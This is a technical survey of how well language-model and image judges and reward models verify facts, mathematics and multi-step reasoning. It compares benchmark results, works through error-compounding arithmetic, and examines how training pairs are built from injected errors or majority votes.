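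The gap between safety and mathematics is weak evidence about error types, though, because in most safety pairs one answer refuses and the other complies, so a judge can choose between them just by spotting the refusal. The chat pairs are a better comparison because they depend on facts. Chat's lead over mathematics is 9 points, compared with 35 for safety.

The table compares strong judges from 2024 with some of the best later results. The sources include *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained judges to reason before giving a verdict, and *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), whose judge writes out its reasoning only when it is uncertain. All scores are percentages.

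| Benchmark and category | Judge from 2024 | Score | Later judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | ArmoRM | 97.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.4 |
| RewardBench, chat hard | ArmoRM | 76.8 | J1, 70B | 90.1 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 60.6 | *Reason Only When Needed*, 32B | 80.0 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 | o3-mini, high effort | 89.8 |
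| JudgeBench, mathematics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1 | o3-mini, high effort | 87.5 |
| JudgeBench, coding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | o3-mini, high effort | 100.0 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 69.9 | LMUnit, 72B | 87.2 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 62.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 42.5 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 66.3 |

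None of the later judges is among the strongest models at the end of 2026, so the right-hand column is a lower bound on what judges can do. Newer papers also don't always report higher scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a best overall score of 74.4% on RewardBench 2, from a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1% a year earlier.

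On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally accurate in all four categories, so the table nearly compares gains from equal starting points. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, was 21 to 36 points better on reasoning, mathematics and coding, but only 5 points better on knowledge. On RM-Bench, the mathematics score rose by 19 points between the two judges in the table, while the other three categories rose by an average of about 6 (safety had almost no room to improve). Both results conflict with the idea that judges improve slowest on reasoning. However, they compare different models, and o3-mini is a general-purpose model that was not trained specifically to judge.

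Malik and colleagues' table of top models includes 17 judges that developers did train for the task, and all 17 still score higher on factuality than on mathematics. Three of the four general-purpose models in the same table, however, score higher on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 75.5% on factuality and 89.8% on mathematics.

All 21 models score lower on precise instruction following than on the other two categories. Claude Opus 4 scores 82.7% on factuality but only 41.9% on precise instruction following. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that checkability determines how well a judge does, because the prompt and the answer contain everything the judge needs. Judges may struggle because a constraint on letters or sentence endings requires checking every one, while training on preferences mostly teaches them to respond to overall quality. For constraints like these,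 running a short program makes more sense than training a better judge.

### Gains from training the same model

J1 provides the best before-and-after data for a single text judge. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama models of two sizes with reinforcement learning on 22,000 answer pairs. They tested the models on RewardBench and PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs of right and wrong answers to five standard tests: MMLU-Pro (college exam questions), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (explicit instructions). The table gives accuracy in percent and the gain in percentage points.

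| Category | 8B before | 8B after | Gain | 70B before | 70B after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 92.7 | 92.9 | +0.2 | 96.9 | 96.1 | −0.8 |
| RewardBench: chat hard | 46.1 | 80.3 | +34.2 | 77.4 | 90.1 | +12.7 |
| RewardBench: safety | 64.4 | 85.6 | +21.2 | 77.6 | 91.9 | +14.3 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 74.7 | 83.9 | +9.2 | 89.6 | 94.9 | +5.3 |
| PPE: MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 65.6 | +9.3 | 72.1 | 79.0 | +6.9 |
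| PPE: MATH | 62.9 | 70.0 | +7.1 | 73.1 | 86.0 | +12.9 |
| PPE: GPQA | 51.4 | 53.2 | +1.8 | 61.2 | 65.9 | +4.7 |
| PPE: MBPP-Plus | 50.1 | 53.1 | +3.0 | 59.6 | 66.0 | +6.4 |
| PPE: IFEval | 52.8 | 54.0 | +1.2 | 62.3 | 67.3 | +5.0 |

The RewardBench results resemble the pattern in image judges, with scores rising much less on reasoning than on chat hard and safety. For the 70B judge, this is mostly because it made fewer mistakes on reasoning to begin with. Training removed 51% of its mistakes on reasoning, 56% on chat hard and 64% on safety. The 8B judge improved less evenly, losing 36% of its mistakes on reasoning and around 60% on the other two, although its starting scores may come from the public leaderboard rather than the same test procedure.

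The large gain on chat hard also has a simpler explanation than checkability. Whitehouse and colleagues made 17,000 of their training pairs by altering a user's request and having a model answer the altered version, and about half of the chat hard pairs were made in nearly the same way. The team also used overall RewardBench accuracy to select its models, which favours that benchmark over PPE.

On PPE, the 70B judge started at almost the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MATH, but training added 6.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 12.9 on MATH. The gain on MATH was the largest of the five subjects, probably because the remaining 5,000 training pairs are answers to MATH problems. On IFEval, where the judge can check the answer against the prompt, accuracy rose by no more than 5 points at either model size.

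Relying on RewardBench alone can be misleading. The 8B version of EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, scored 13.5 points higher than the untrained Llama on RewardBench overall but nearly 2 points lower on PPE Correctness.

JudgeBench allows a similar comparison for two judges that the company Skywork trained from Llama 3.1. The 8B judge scored 28.6 points higher than its base model on mathematics, 13.0 on knowledge and 8.2 on reasoning, with no change on coding. The 70B judge gained 12.5, 4.5 and 6.1 points in the same three categories and lost 4.8 on coding. These differences are noisy, and the base models may have had a different prompt, but both judges again improved more on mathematics than on knowledge.

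RewardBench 2 makes it possible to compare two generations of reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Between Skywork-Reward and its successor from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which relies on more carefully curated preference data, accuracy rose by:

- 14.7 points on factuality (from 69.9% to 84.6%)
- 14.8 points on mathematics (from 62.8% to 77.6%)
- 23.8 points on precise instruction following (from 42.5% to 66.3%).

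By the standard error formula from the previous section, the difference between the factuality and mathematics gains has a standard error of about 5 points. A true gap of 10 points in either direction is therefore possible, but a gap as large as the one in the image judges is not.

A controlled experiment by Malik and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained reward models from five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. For every base model, training on Tulu gave a higher factuality score than training on Skywork, by 10.9 points on average. On mathematics, the average difference was 0.2 points, and which dataset gave the higher score depended on the base model. The base model mattered more there. Judges built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for the judge built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

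So the choice between these two datasets affected factuality but hardly affected mathematics. This shows only that neither dataset was better for mathematics than the other. The second generation of Skywork models suggests that preference data can help with mathematics.

Training on the wrong mixture of data can also weaken an existing skill. In *VERA* (2026), further training on general judgements and preferences, with no objective for safety, raised scores in the other five categories of RewardBench 2, but safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4% in the 8B judge.

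### Facts from a source and facts from memory

Checking a fact, such as the population in the Iceland example, against a source is a different skill from remembering it, and all the factual categories above test memory. In RewardBench 2 factuality, RM-Bench chat, JudgeBench knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the judge sees a question and some answers but no reference document. Their scores therefore aren't evidence of how fast judges improve at checking claims against a source, which is the closer parallel to checking a description against an image.

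Training raises judges' accuracy on tasks that rely on recalling facts. The gains above range from 1.8 points on GPQA for the smaller J1 judge to 14.7 on RewardBench 2 factuality for Skywork-Reward-V2. It is less clear whether training adds factual knowledge. MMLU-Pro and GPQA include physics and chemistry questions that require calculation as well as recall, so better reasoning could account for some of the improvement.

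Training may also help a judge make better use of knowledge it already has. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the correct answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement". A reward model barely separated the two, scoring the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Training the judge to ignore length would remove the longer answer's advantage, but it would help the judge separate the two short answers only if the model already had some knowledge of the difference. Sensitivity to form is common in reward models. *reWordBench* found that rewording the input without changing its meaning can push strong reward models below chance.

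The RewardBench 2 gains on factuality may also come from the judge learning to agree with other language models, including where they are wrong. Language models supplied the labels, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the Tulu data the judge was trained on. Human fact-checkers would have to relabel a sample of the pairs to measure this effect.

More time to think helps a judge less with recalling facts than with reasoning. A judge can often work out a missing formula, but not a missing population figure. When Tan and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose by 20.4 points on reasoning and 16.7 on coding, but by only 4.5 on knowledge. The knowledge gain is 7 of 154 pairs, less than one standard error.

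### Which version of the claim holds for text

Training does not improve text-only judges faster on checkable errors than on reasoning. J1 gained more on mathematics than on exam knowledge from nearly equal starting points, and the two generations of Skywork reward models improved equally on mathematics and facts. Precise instruction following, the most checkable category, had the lowest scores, and J1's gains on IFEval were small.

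The results better fit a narrower claim, that a text judge improves most on the kinds of mistakes its training pairs contain, provided the underlying model can already work out or recall the right answer. That would explain why J1 gained so much on altered requests and competition mathematics, and so little on graduate-level science. It also fits the weak results on natural bugs in code. However, no experiment here varied the training pairs and the model's ability separately.

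Even this version tests only judgments of whole answers. In nearly all the mathematics pairs, one solution reaches the right result and the other doesn't, so a judge that solves the problem itself can pick the correct solution without finding the step where the other went wrong.

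## Why a chain of steps is harder to judge than a single claim

When a judge is given a single solution and must say whether every step is correct, working out the answer isn't enough. Researchers have offered several explanations for why this is harder than checking one claim against an image or a source, but each accounts for only part of the difference.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

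In the Iceland example, a judge can check a bar height against the chart alone, but to check the subtracted percentages it needs the problem and everything the earlier steps established. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its definition of a verifier. The verifier receives the problem x₀ and the steps x₁ to xₜ, and outputs YES if xₜ legitimately follows from what comes before and NO otherwise. To judge a whole solution, one runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two steps, and so on. The first NO marks the first faulty step, and later outputs don't count.

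Some faults are omissions. A proof by cases can handle four cases correctly and miss a fifth. The only faulty step is then the conclusion, and the judge has to think of the missing case to find the fault.

The way a model writes its reasoning can reduce the dependence. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested five open models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The models reasoned in very small steps, each stating one relation between two things. Before a model could continue, a separate verifier checked each step against the documents and the earlier steps, and explained how to fix any step that failed. Answer accuracy was on average 8.8 percentage points higher than with the strongest baseline. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

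A chain of reasoning can therefore become almost as easy to check as a list of separate claims, provided every step is small and has a source. But the test conditions favoured the method, because Kwon and colleagues first removed the questions for which their software found no fully checkable path to the answer, between 3% and 14% of each validation set. And most steps in a mathematical argument have no source document.

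Checking a perceptual claim can also require looking at more than one part of an image. To check that "the 2019 bar is the tallest," a judge has to look at every bar, and to check a count of people in a crowd, it has to look at the whole image.

### How small error rates multiply

Suppose a judge checks a solution one step at a time and wrongly flags a sound step with probability a. A flawless solution of n steps passes only if the judge passes every step. If its mistakes are independent, the probabilities multiply:

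P(pass) = (1 − a)ⁿ ≈ e^(−an)

The table gives the share of flawless solutions that pass.

| False alarms per sound step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To pass 90% of flawless 200-step solutions, the judge can afford only about one false alarm in 1,900 steps.

A first error is also harder to locate the later it occurs. If the judge wrongly flags a sound step with probability a and catches a bad one with probability d, it finds a first error at step k with probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × d, because it must first pass the k − 1 sound steps. With a = 2% and d = 80%, that is 74% for an error at step 5 and 36% for one at step 40. The judge does reject more flawed solutions as length increases, but only because it has more sound steps to flag wrongly. It rejects 93% of 50-step solutions that contain one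 bad step, and also 64% of those that contain none.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked models to find the first mistake in a solution by giving one verdict on the whole solution, a yes or no for each step, or written reasoning before each yes or no. Accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably from the first method to the last. They suspect that every additional output gives the model another chance to report a mistake. That could explain the drop between one verdict and many, but it can't fully explain the further drop when models wrote out their reasoning. Both step-by-step methods produce one verdict per step, so writing the reasoning must have raised the rate of false alarms per step.

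The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but real mistakes cluster. Let A be the judge's false-alarm rate on a particular solution, and let a be the average of A across solutions. The pass rate is then the average of (1 − A)ⁿ, which is never lower than (1 − a)ⁿ because (1 − A)ⁿ is a convex function of A. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of the steps in one solution out of ten, perhaps because of unfamiliar notation, and none in the others. The average false-alarm rate is still 2%, but 90% of flawless solutions pass, whether they have 50 steps or 200.

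So clustering makes long solutions much less of a problem than the table suggests. But the judge keeps failing the same solutions, and judging them again may not fix this. If its mistakes were independent, taking the majority of five verdicts on each step would cut a 2% false-alarm rate to below 0.01%, and 98% of flawless 200-step solutions would pass. Voting makes no difference if the judge flags the same sound steps every time.

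The same arithmetic applies beyond reasoning. An image description with 50 statements also gives a judge 50 chances to raise a false alarm. But each false alarm matters less there, because a developer can score a description by its share of correct statements, while a single invalid step usually makes a whole proof invalid.

### When judging requires solving

People often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this assumption into something measurable, the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers from a generator f. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, J(f) is simply its accuracy. A verifier g gives each answer a score û_g, and a function w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap is the improvement that the reweighting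 brings:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

If a generator is right 40% of the time, and 55% of the answers that survive the filter are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives 25%. (Song and colleagues do the division separately for each question and then average.)

Despite its name, the gap doesn't compare a model's accuracy at solving with its accuracy at checking. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share t of the right answers and a share u of the wrong ones. The accuracy after filtering is

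p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × u),

which is higher than p whenever t is larger than u. A mediocre verifier can produce a positive gap.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On grade-school mathematics, the gain from filtering answers with a verifier grew as the verifier got stronger and shrank as the generator got stronger. The smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers.

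Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Yet when Qwen-2 models checked their own 4-by-4 grids, accuracy rose from 9% to 26% for the 72-billion-parameter model and did not improve for the smaller ones. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but hardly any checked sudoku, so models may not have learned to carry out a check that is easy for a computer program.

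On factual trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this because a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, and asking it again adds no information.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that a model can partly know a fact. In the study, eight open models learned invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and were tested throughout training. They could recognise a fact before they could produce it, and they stayed better at recognising it when training moved on to other subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score for 50% of the games, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

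These percentages aren't directly comparable, since guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on exact scores. The two studies also set different tasks. Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own wrong answers, which they were already inclined to accept, while the wrong basketball scores came from outside. Judging another model's work is often closer to the basketball task. A judge can catch a false claim about a fact that it couldn't have recalled. It may also accept an outdated claim, as did the models that Davidson and colleagues retrained on a changed fact, which gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one.

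Recognition helps less with a calculation that the judge has never seen. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. As problems got harder, they rejected more of the correct answers. On the hard problems, 39.1% of these false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

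That leaves most of the false rejections unexplained, though the labels may account for some of them. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final result is right, so they mark a verifier as mistaken when it rejects a right result because of a bad step. Some of these rejections could therefore be good judgments, especially on hard problems, where flawed steps behind a correct answer were common in ProcessBench.

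The strength of the model that wrote a wrong answer consistently affected how often verifiers caught it, but difficulty did not. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. If both generators were right half the time and the verifier accepted 95% of right answers, then by the formula above, filtering would raise the accuracy of the weaker model's answers to 75% and that of the stronger model's to 53%. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to see, while strong models more often build a consistent argument on an early oversight.

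A stronger judge doesn't always overcome this difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy closely followed its own ability to solve them, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the judge was. The largest judges tested were GPT-4o and 72-billion-parameter open models, so the ceiling may be higher now. These patterns are good evidence that judging an answer often involves solving the problem, but they also appeared on general knowledge questions, so they don't show that reasoning is harder to judge than facts.

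*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations make wrong answers easier to catch, using three language models as raters on mathematics and factual questions. Its measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater can't do well by trusting a model that is usually right. Seven models wrote the answers, and the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for telling right from wrong. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on preferences also made its errors harder to see. On wrong answers to grade-school problems that had fooled raters without the explanation, the raters' accuracy with the explanation fell from 72% before this training to 60% after it.

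Zhu and colleagues think preference training makes faulty explanations more fluent and removes cues to the errors. A simpler possibility is that better models get only the harder questions wrong, so their remaining errors are subtle. Comparing an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem helped with mathematics, while checking against an outside source helped with factual questions.

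### Finding the mistake is a separate skill

Judging a solution takes more than being able to solve the problem. In 2023, models that could do a calculation often failed to notice when someone else got it wrong. Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best model tested, correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in 52.9% of cases.

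Repairing a mistake was easier than finding it. When Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and had it continue from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they chose the step at random, it corrected 5% to 22%. Some of the corrections therefore came from having a second attempt, but knowing the location multiplied the success rate by 1.7 to 3.5.

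Training improved PaLM 2's ability to locate mistakes, even on tasks left out of the training. A smaller version of the model was trained on four tasks and tested on a fifth, with each of the five tasks left out in turn. It beat the larger version without this training on four of the five, by 4 to 23 points, but its accuracy was still at most 38%.

Newer models do much better on routine material. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested three open models with 14 to 20 billion parameters on standard solutions to linear equations. The models located the first error, or correctly reported none, in 86% to 98% of the solutions. Word problems remained difficult for longer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a reference solution, so they no longer had to solve the problem, and reports that they still struggled to locate the error. An inability to solve the problems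 therefore can't fully explain why the models missed errors.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of four small models to see how solving a problem differs from checking a solution. Each problem was a sum such as 5 + 8, followed by a sentence stating the result. All four models computed every sum correctly. They also caught many errors when the result in the equation differed from the one in the sentence, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They caught far fewer when the same wrong number appeared in both places, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered only 12.4% of these test pairs correctly.

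The reason seems to be the order in which a language model processes information through its stack of layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to a few components in the middle layers that compare the digits of the two numbers. The correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, so the model produces its verdict without using it. When the researchers copied activity from a high layer back into a low one, most of the missing ability appeared.

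The demonstration used a very small problem and models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, which gave their verdict immediately. A judge that instead writes out "5 + 8 = 13" before deciding has the sum in its own text, where every layer can use it.

### Valid solutions in an unusual form

A judge may also have learned what correct solutions usually look like, which stops working when someone solves a problem differently. Mazdarani and Toxtli tested this with equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then 7, and divides by 2 to get x = −6. An unusual one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, a valid but unnecessary step. A program checked every step with exact arithmetic, so the labels are reliable.

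The three open models wrongly rejected 2% to 8% of valid standard solutions, but 76%, 84% and 85% of valid unusual ones. Across all the unusual solutions, valid and flawed, they correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 14% to 24% of cases.

Some of these rejections may be defensible. Two of the six kinds of detour, multiplying by an expression containing x and squaring both sides, can introduce false solutions. The benchmark accepts them only because the written solution later checks every candidate, and a strict judge might still reject them. But these two kinds make up only a third of the unusual solutions, so rejecting all of them would give a rejection rate of 33%.

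The unfamiliar steps even affected verdicts on the final answer, which could always be checked by substituting it into the original equation. Some solutions contained an error in the middle but ended with the correct value of x. When asked only whether the final answer was right, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was correct on 97% of these solutions if the rest of the solution was standard and on 68% if it was unusual.

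Voting did not fix this clustered kind of mistake. With seven samples per solution, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy at telling valid from invalid unusual solutions fell from 54% to 31%. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a systematic mistake. That can't be the full explanation, because voting on a mistake the model makes consistently should leave accuracy about the same. The voted answers are also inconsistent. On valid unusual solutions, the vote on validity was wrong 81% of the time, while the vote on location correctly reported no faulty step 96% of the time. The two votes were separate, and something in the sampling or counting probably contributed to the drop.

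A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to avoid valid methods that the judge hasn't seen.

### The advantage of exact rules

Reasoning should arguably be easier to judge than perception. Whether a caption is accurate enough is partly a matter of opinion, but we can use algebra to check whether 4x = −24 follows from 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. A program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language, but no comparable program exists for captions.

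For some problems, checking a solution also provably takes less computation than finding one, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. Balcan and colleagues use the example of a logical formula that is true for exactly one assignment of true and false values to its variables. No known efficient method finds this assignment in general, but anyone can check a proposed one clause by clause.

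Judging's advantage over solving can disappear if the judge has to approve each step as it comes. Suppose each problem has a single accepted solution and there are few possible steps. A verifier that accepts only steps in that solution can then be used to find it, by trying every possible first step until the verifier outputs YES, keeping that step, and repeating for the next one. This kind of judging is therefore as hard as solving. But the standard is unusually demanding, because the verifier must also reject valid steps that don't lead to the solution.

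Balcan and colleagues also asked how many labelled solutions it takes to learn a good verifier. They assume that a perfect verifier exists among the candidates, and that each flawed training solution has its first faulty step marked. For solutions of up to T steps, the number needed is at most of the order of

(1/ε) × (V × log T + log(1/δ)),

where ε is the share of new solutions on which the verifier may fail, δ is the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate verifiers is. Length enters only through its logarithm. Going from 10 steps to 200 multiplies the main term by 2.3, not by 20. This doesn't contradict the multiplication of errors. The learner picks a verifier that gets whole solutions right, so its error rate per step has to be lower when solutions are longer.

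The guarantee holds only for solutions like those in the training data. When a model receives a verdict and tries again, the verdict leads it to produce a different kind of solution. Even without this change, repeated attempts raise the chance that the judge accepts at least one flawed solution. If the judge accepts 5% of flawed solutions and a model makes 20 independent flawed attempts, that chance is 64%.

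Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stricter goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty solution on most problems, whatever the model tries. The amount of training data needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. If there are only a few and the training data lists them all, the number of problems needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. With a million candidates and 5% for both ε and δ, about 340 problems are enough. If each problem has many correct solutions and the data shows one at random, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For the same million candidates, their bound is roughly 300 million examples if the verifier should also accept 95% of correct solutions.

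These are worst-case figures, and real models are far from arbitrary lists of candidates. But the method behind the larger figure illustrates the difficulty with unusual solutions. It keeps every candidate that fits the data and accepts a solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. It never accepts a faulty solution, but it rejects many valid ones until the data is varied enough.

Exact rules make that variety easy to produce. Mazdarani and Toxtli generated 27,000 labelled solutions, two thirds of them unusual, and fine-tuned their three models on this material. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning did best, after training on a filtered set of 4,000 examples whose explanations a stronger model had rewritten. Its accuracy at locating the first error in unusual solutions rose from 20% to 94%, a larger gain than any image judge made on hallucinations in the earlier comparisons.

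The other results were less reliable. The same recipe raised Qwen3-14B only from 14% to 37%, and the model still accepted most flawed solutions. Phi-4-Reasoning, trained on the full set without the rewritten explanations, also began to accept most solutions with wrong answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test used the same six kinds of detour as the training data. Testing on a seventh kind would show whether the successful model learned to check algebra or only to recognize those six kinds.

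## Making training pairs: injected errors and natural errors

A program can produce and check thousands of flawed algebra solutions, but no such program exists for most questions about images. Developers therefore usually train image judges on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. They get the worse answer either by injecting a mistake into a good answer or by collecting a natural error, one that a model made while trying to answer correctly. Injection works well for visual details but less well for multi-step reasoning, which helps explain why training data skews towards perception errors.

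In the Iceland example, a developer can change "a fall of 50%" to "a fall of 30%" in a description of the chart without changing anything else. Injecting a reasoning error into the correct solution takes more work. If the developer changes only the third step, so that it gives 440,000 visitors, the fourth step still compares 320,000 with the population. The solution then contradicts itself, and a judge can reject it without redoing any calculation. To hide the error, the developer would have to rewrite every later step to match.

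### A recipe without human labels

Lin and colleagues combined both kinds of error in the training data for their image judge. They started from about 100,000 prompts with images, and the untrained Llama-3.2-11B wrote all the answers.

For captions and other long answers, the model answered each prompt twice. It then altered one of them, under instructions to replace one or two details without changing the length, structure or style. The unaltered answer counted as better. In the paper's example, the original describes a downtown area with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories, and the altered version describes a suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories.

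This label is usually right, because the alteration adds a mistake to any the text already had. It can be wrong if the alteration happens to correct an earlier mistake, or if the unaltered answer, which the model wrote separately, contains more mistakes of its own. The instructions also allowed changes to reasoning steps and premises, so the method isn't strictly limited to perception. But Lin and colleagues did not use it for questions with a definite answer, because they thought that changing details doesn't imitate faulty logic well and that swapping one short answer for another often makes the wrong one too obvious.

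The model gave 16 answers to each of those questions, which included multiple choice and numerical problems. If the most common answer appeared at least five times, it counted as better, and a randomly chosen different answer counted as worse.

The current version of the judge then compared each pair several times, in both presentation orders, and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs that the judge got right in both orders, and trained the next version on the reasoning behind those verdicts. A judge that always favours the first answer is right in only one order, so this filter removes its verdicts. The share of data that passed rose from 19% with the untrained judge to 43% by the fourth round.

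The filter checks only the judge's verdict and ignores its reasoning. In one pair, the better caption correctly describes a red bus and the other calls it blue. The judge from the first round chose the correct caption, but explained that both were accurate and that the winner was more detailed. By the third round, the judge gave the other caption's wrong colour as the reason for its choice.

### When the most popular answer is wrong

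A majority vote picks the answer the model gives most often, which may not be the right one. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 35% of samples, gives the same wrong answer in 45%, and spreads the remaining 20% over many other answers. With 16 samples, that wrong answer gets the most votes about 62% of the time and the right answer about 28%, with a tie in the remaining 10%. If ties are broken at random, about two thirds of the pairs containing these two answers have reversed labels.

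The five-vote rule doesn't help here, because one of the two answers almost always reaches five votes. More samples make things worse, and with 64 the popular wrong answer wins about 80% of the time. If the wrong answers were all different, 35% would usually be enough for the right answer to win. For questions with only two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition that the majority answer of a very large sample is wrong whenever the model is right less than half the time.

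These wrong labels are concentrated in difficult problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the most frequent answer was less likely to be right when it had fewer votes, and the relationship was almost linear. A judge therefore gets its least reliable labels on the reasoning problems where it most needs training. Altered captions avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on a vote.

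One remedy, from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to withhold the label unless the top answer has enough votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. In the example above, requiring a lead of four votes would discard about 63% of the draws. The popular wrong answer would still win about four fifths of the remaining draws, so the rule reduces the damage mainly by leaving such questions unlabeled.

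Lin and colleagues' filter may remove some wrong labels too, but it could still raise their share of the training data. Suppose 30% of the labels are reversed and the judge agrees with half of the correct ones in both orders. If it agrees with only 20% of the reversed labels, their share falls to 15%. If it agrees with 60% of them, their share rises to 34%. The second case is plausible because the judge starts out as the same model that gave the popular wrong answer.

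Wrong labels don't always do much harm. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied models that learn to solve mathematics problems with majority votes as the reward. They measured the cosine between the direction in which a batch of labels pushes the model's parameters and the direction the correct labels would push them (1 means the same direction). For majority votes, the cosine was about 1 after correcting for sampling noise. The wrong labels on different problems pushed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

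Mistakes that follow a common rule do not cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1, but it fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share according to response length. Even unrelated mistakes reduced the gains over a whole training run. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with correct labels.

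They trained solvers, so it is uncertain how far this applies to judges. A judge might be more vulnerable, because it could match every majority label by always preferring the answer that the original model gives most often.

### Majority votes against correct answers

Lin and colleagues also tried labelling pairs using the correct answers supplied with the datasets, but majority voting worked better. The judge trained on majority-vote labels scored on average 8.6% higher on the reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% higher on the VQA pairs of Multimodal RewardBench.

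They offer two explanations for majority voting's advantage. First, more pairs survived the filter under majority voting, so the judge had more training data. When they cut the majority-vote data to the size of the other set, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. Second, a judge can choose the correct answer without reasoning soundly. In their example, two responses transcribe a long number from an image, and one of them adds an extra zero. The judge picks the right response but never mentions the zero. It prefers that response for describing the font and layout.

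The second explanation can't fully explain the result, because a judge can also reach a majority-vote label by bad reasoning. If the label is wrong, any reasoning that supports it must be bad. The questions each method selects may matter. The five-vote rule removes questions on which the model's answers are scattered, but the paper describes no such rule for the version with correct answers. That version may include more questions that the model can rarely solve, where a right verdict is more likely to be luck. Using the correct answers only on questions that pass the five-vote rule would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the questions.

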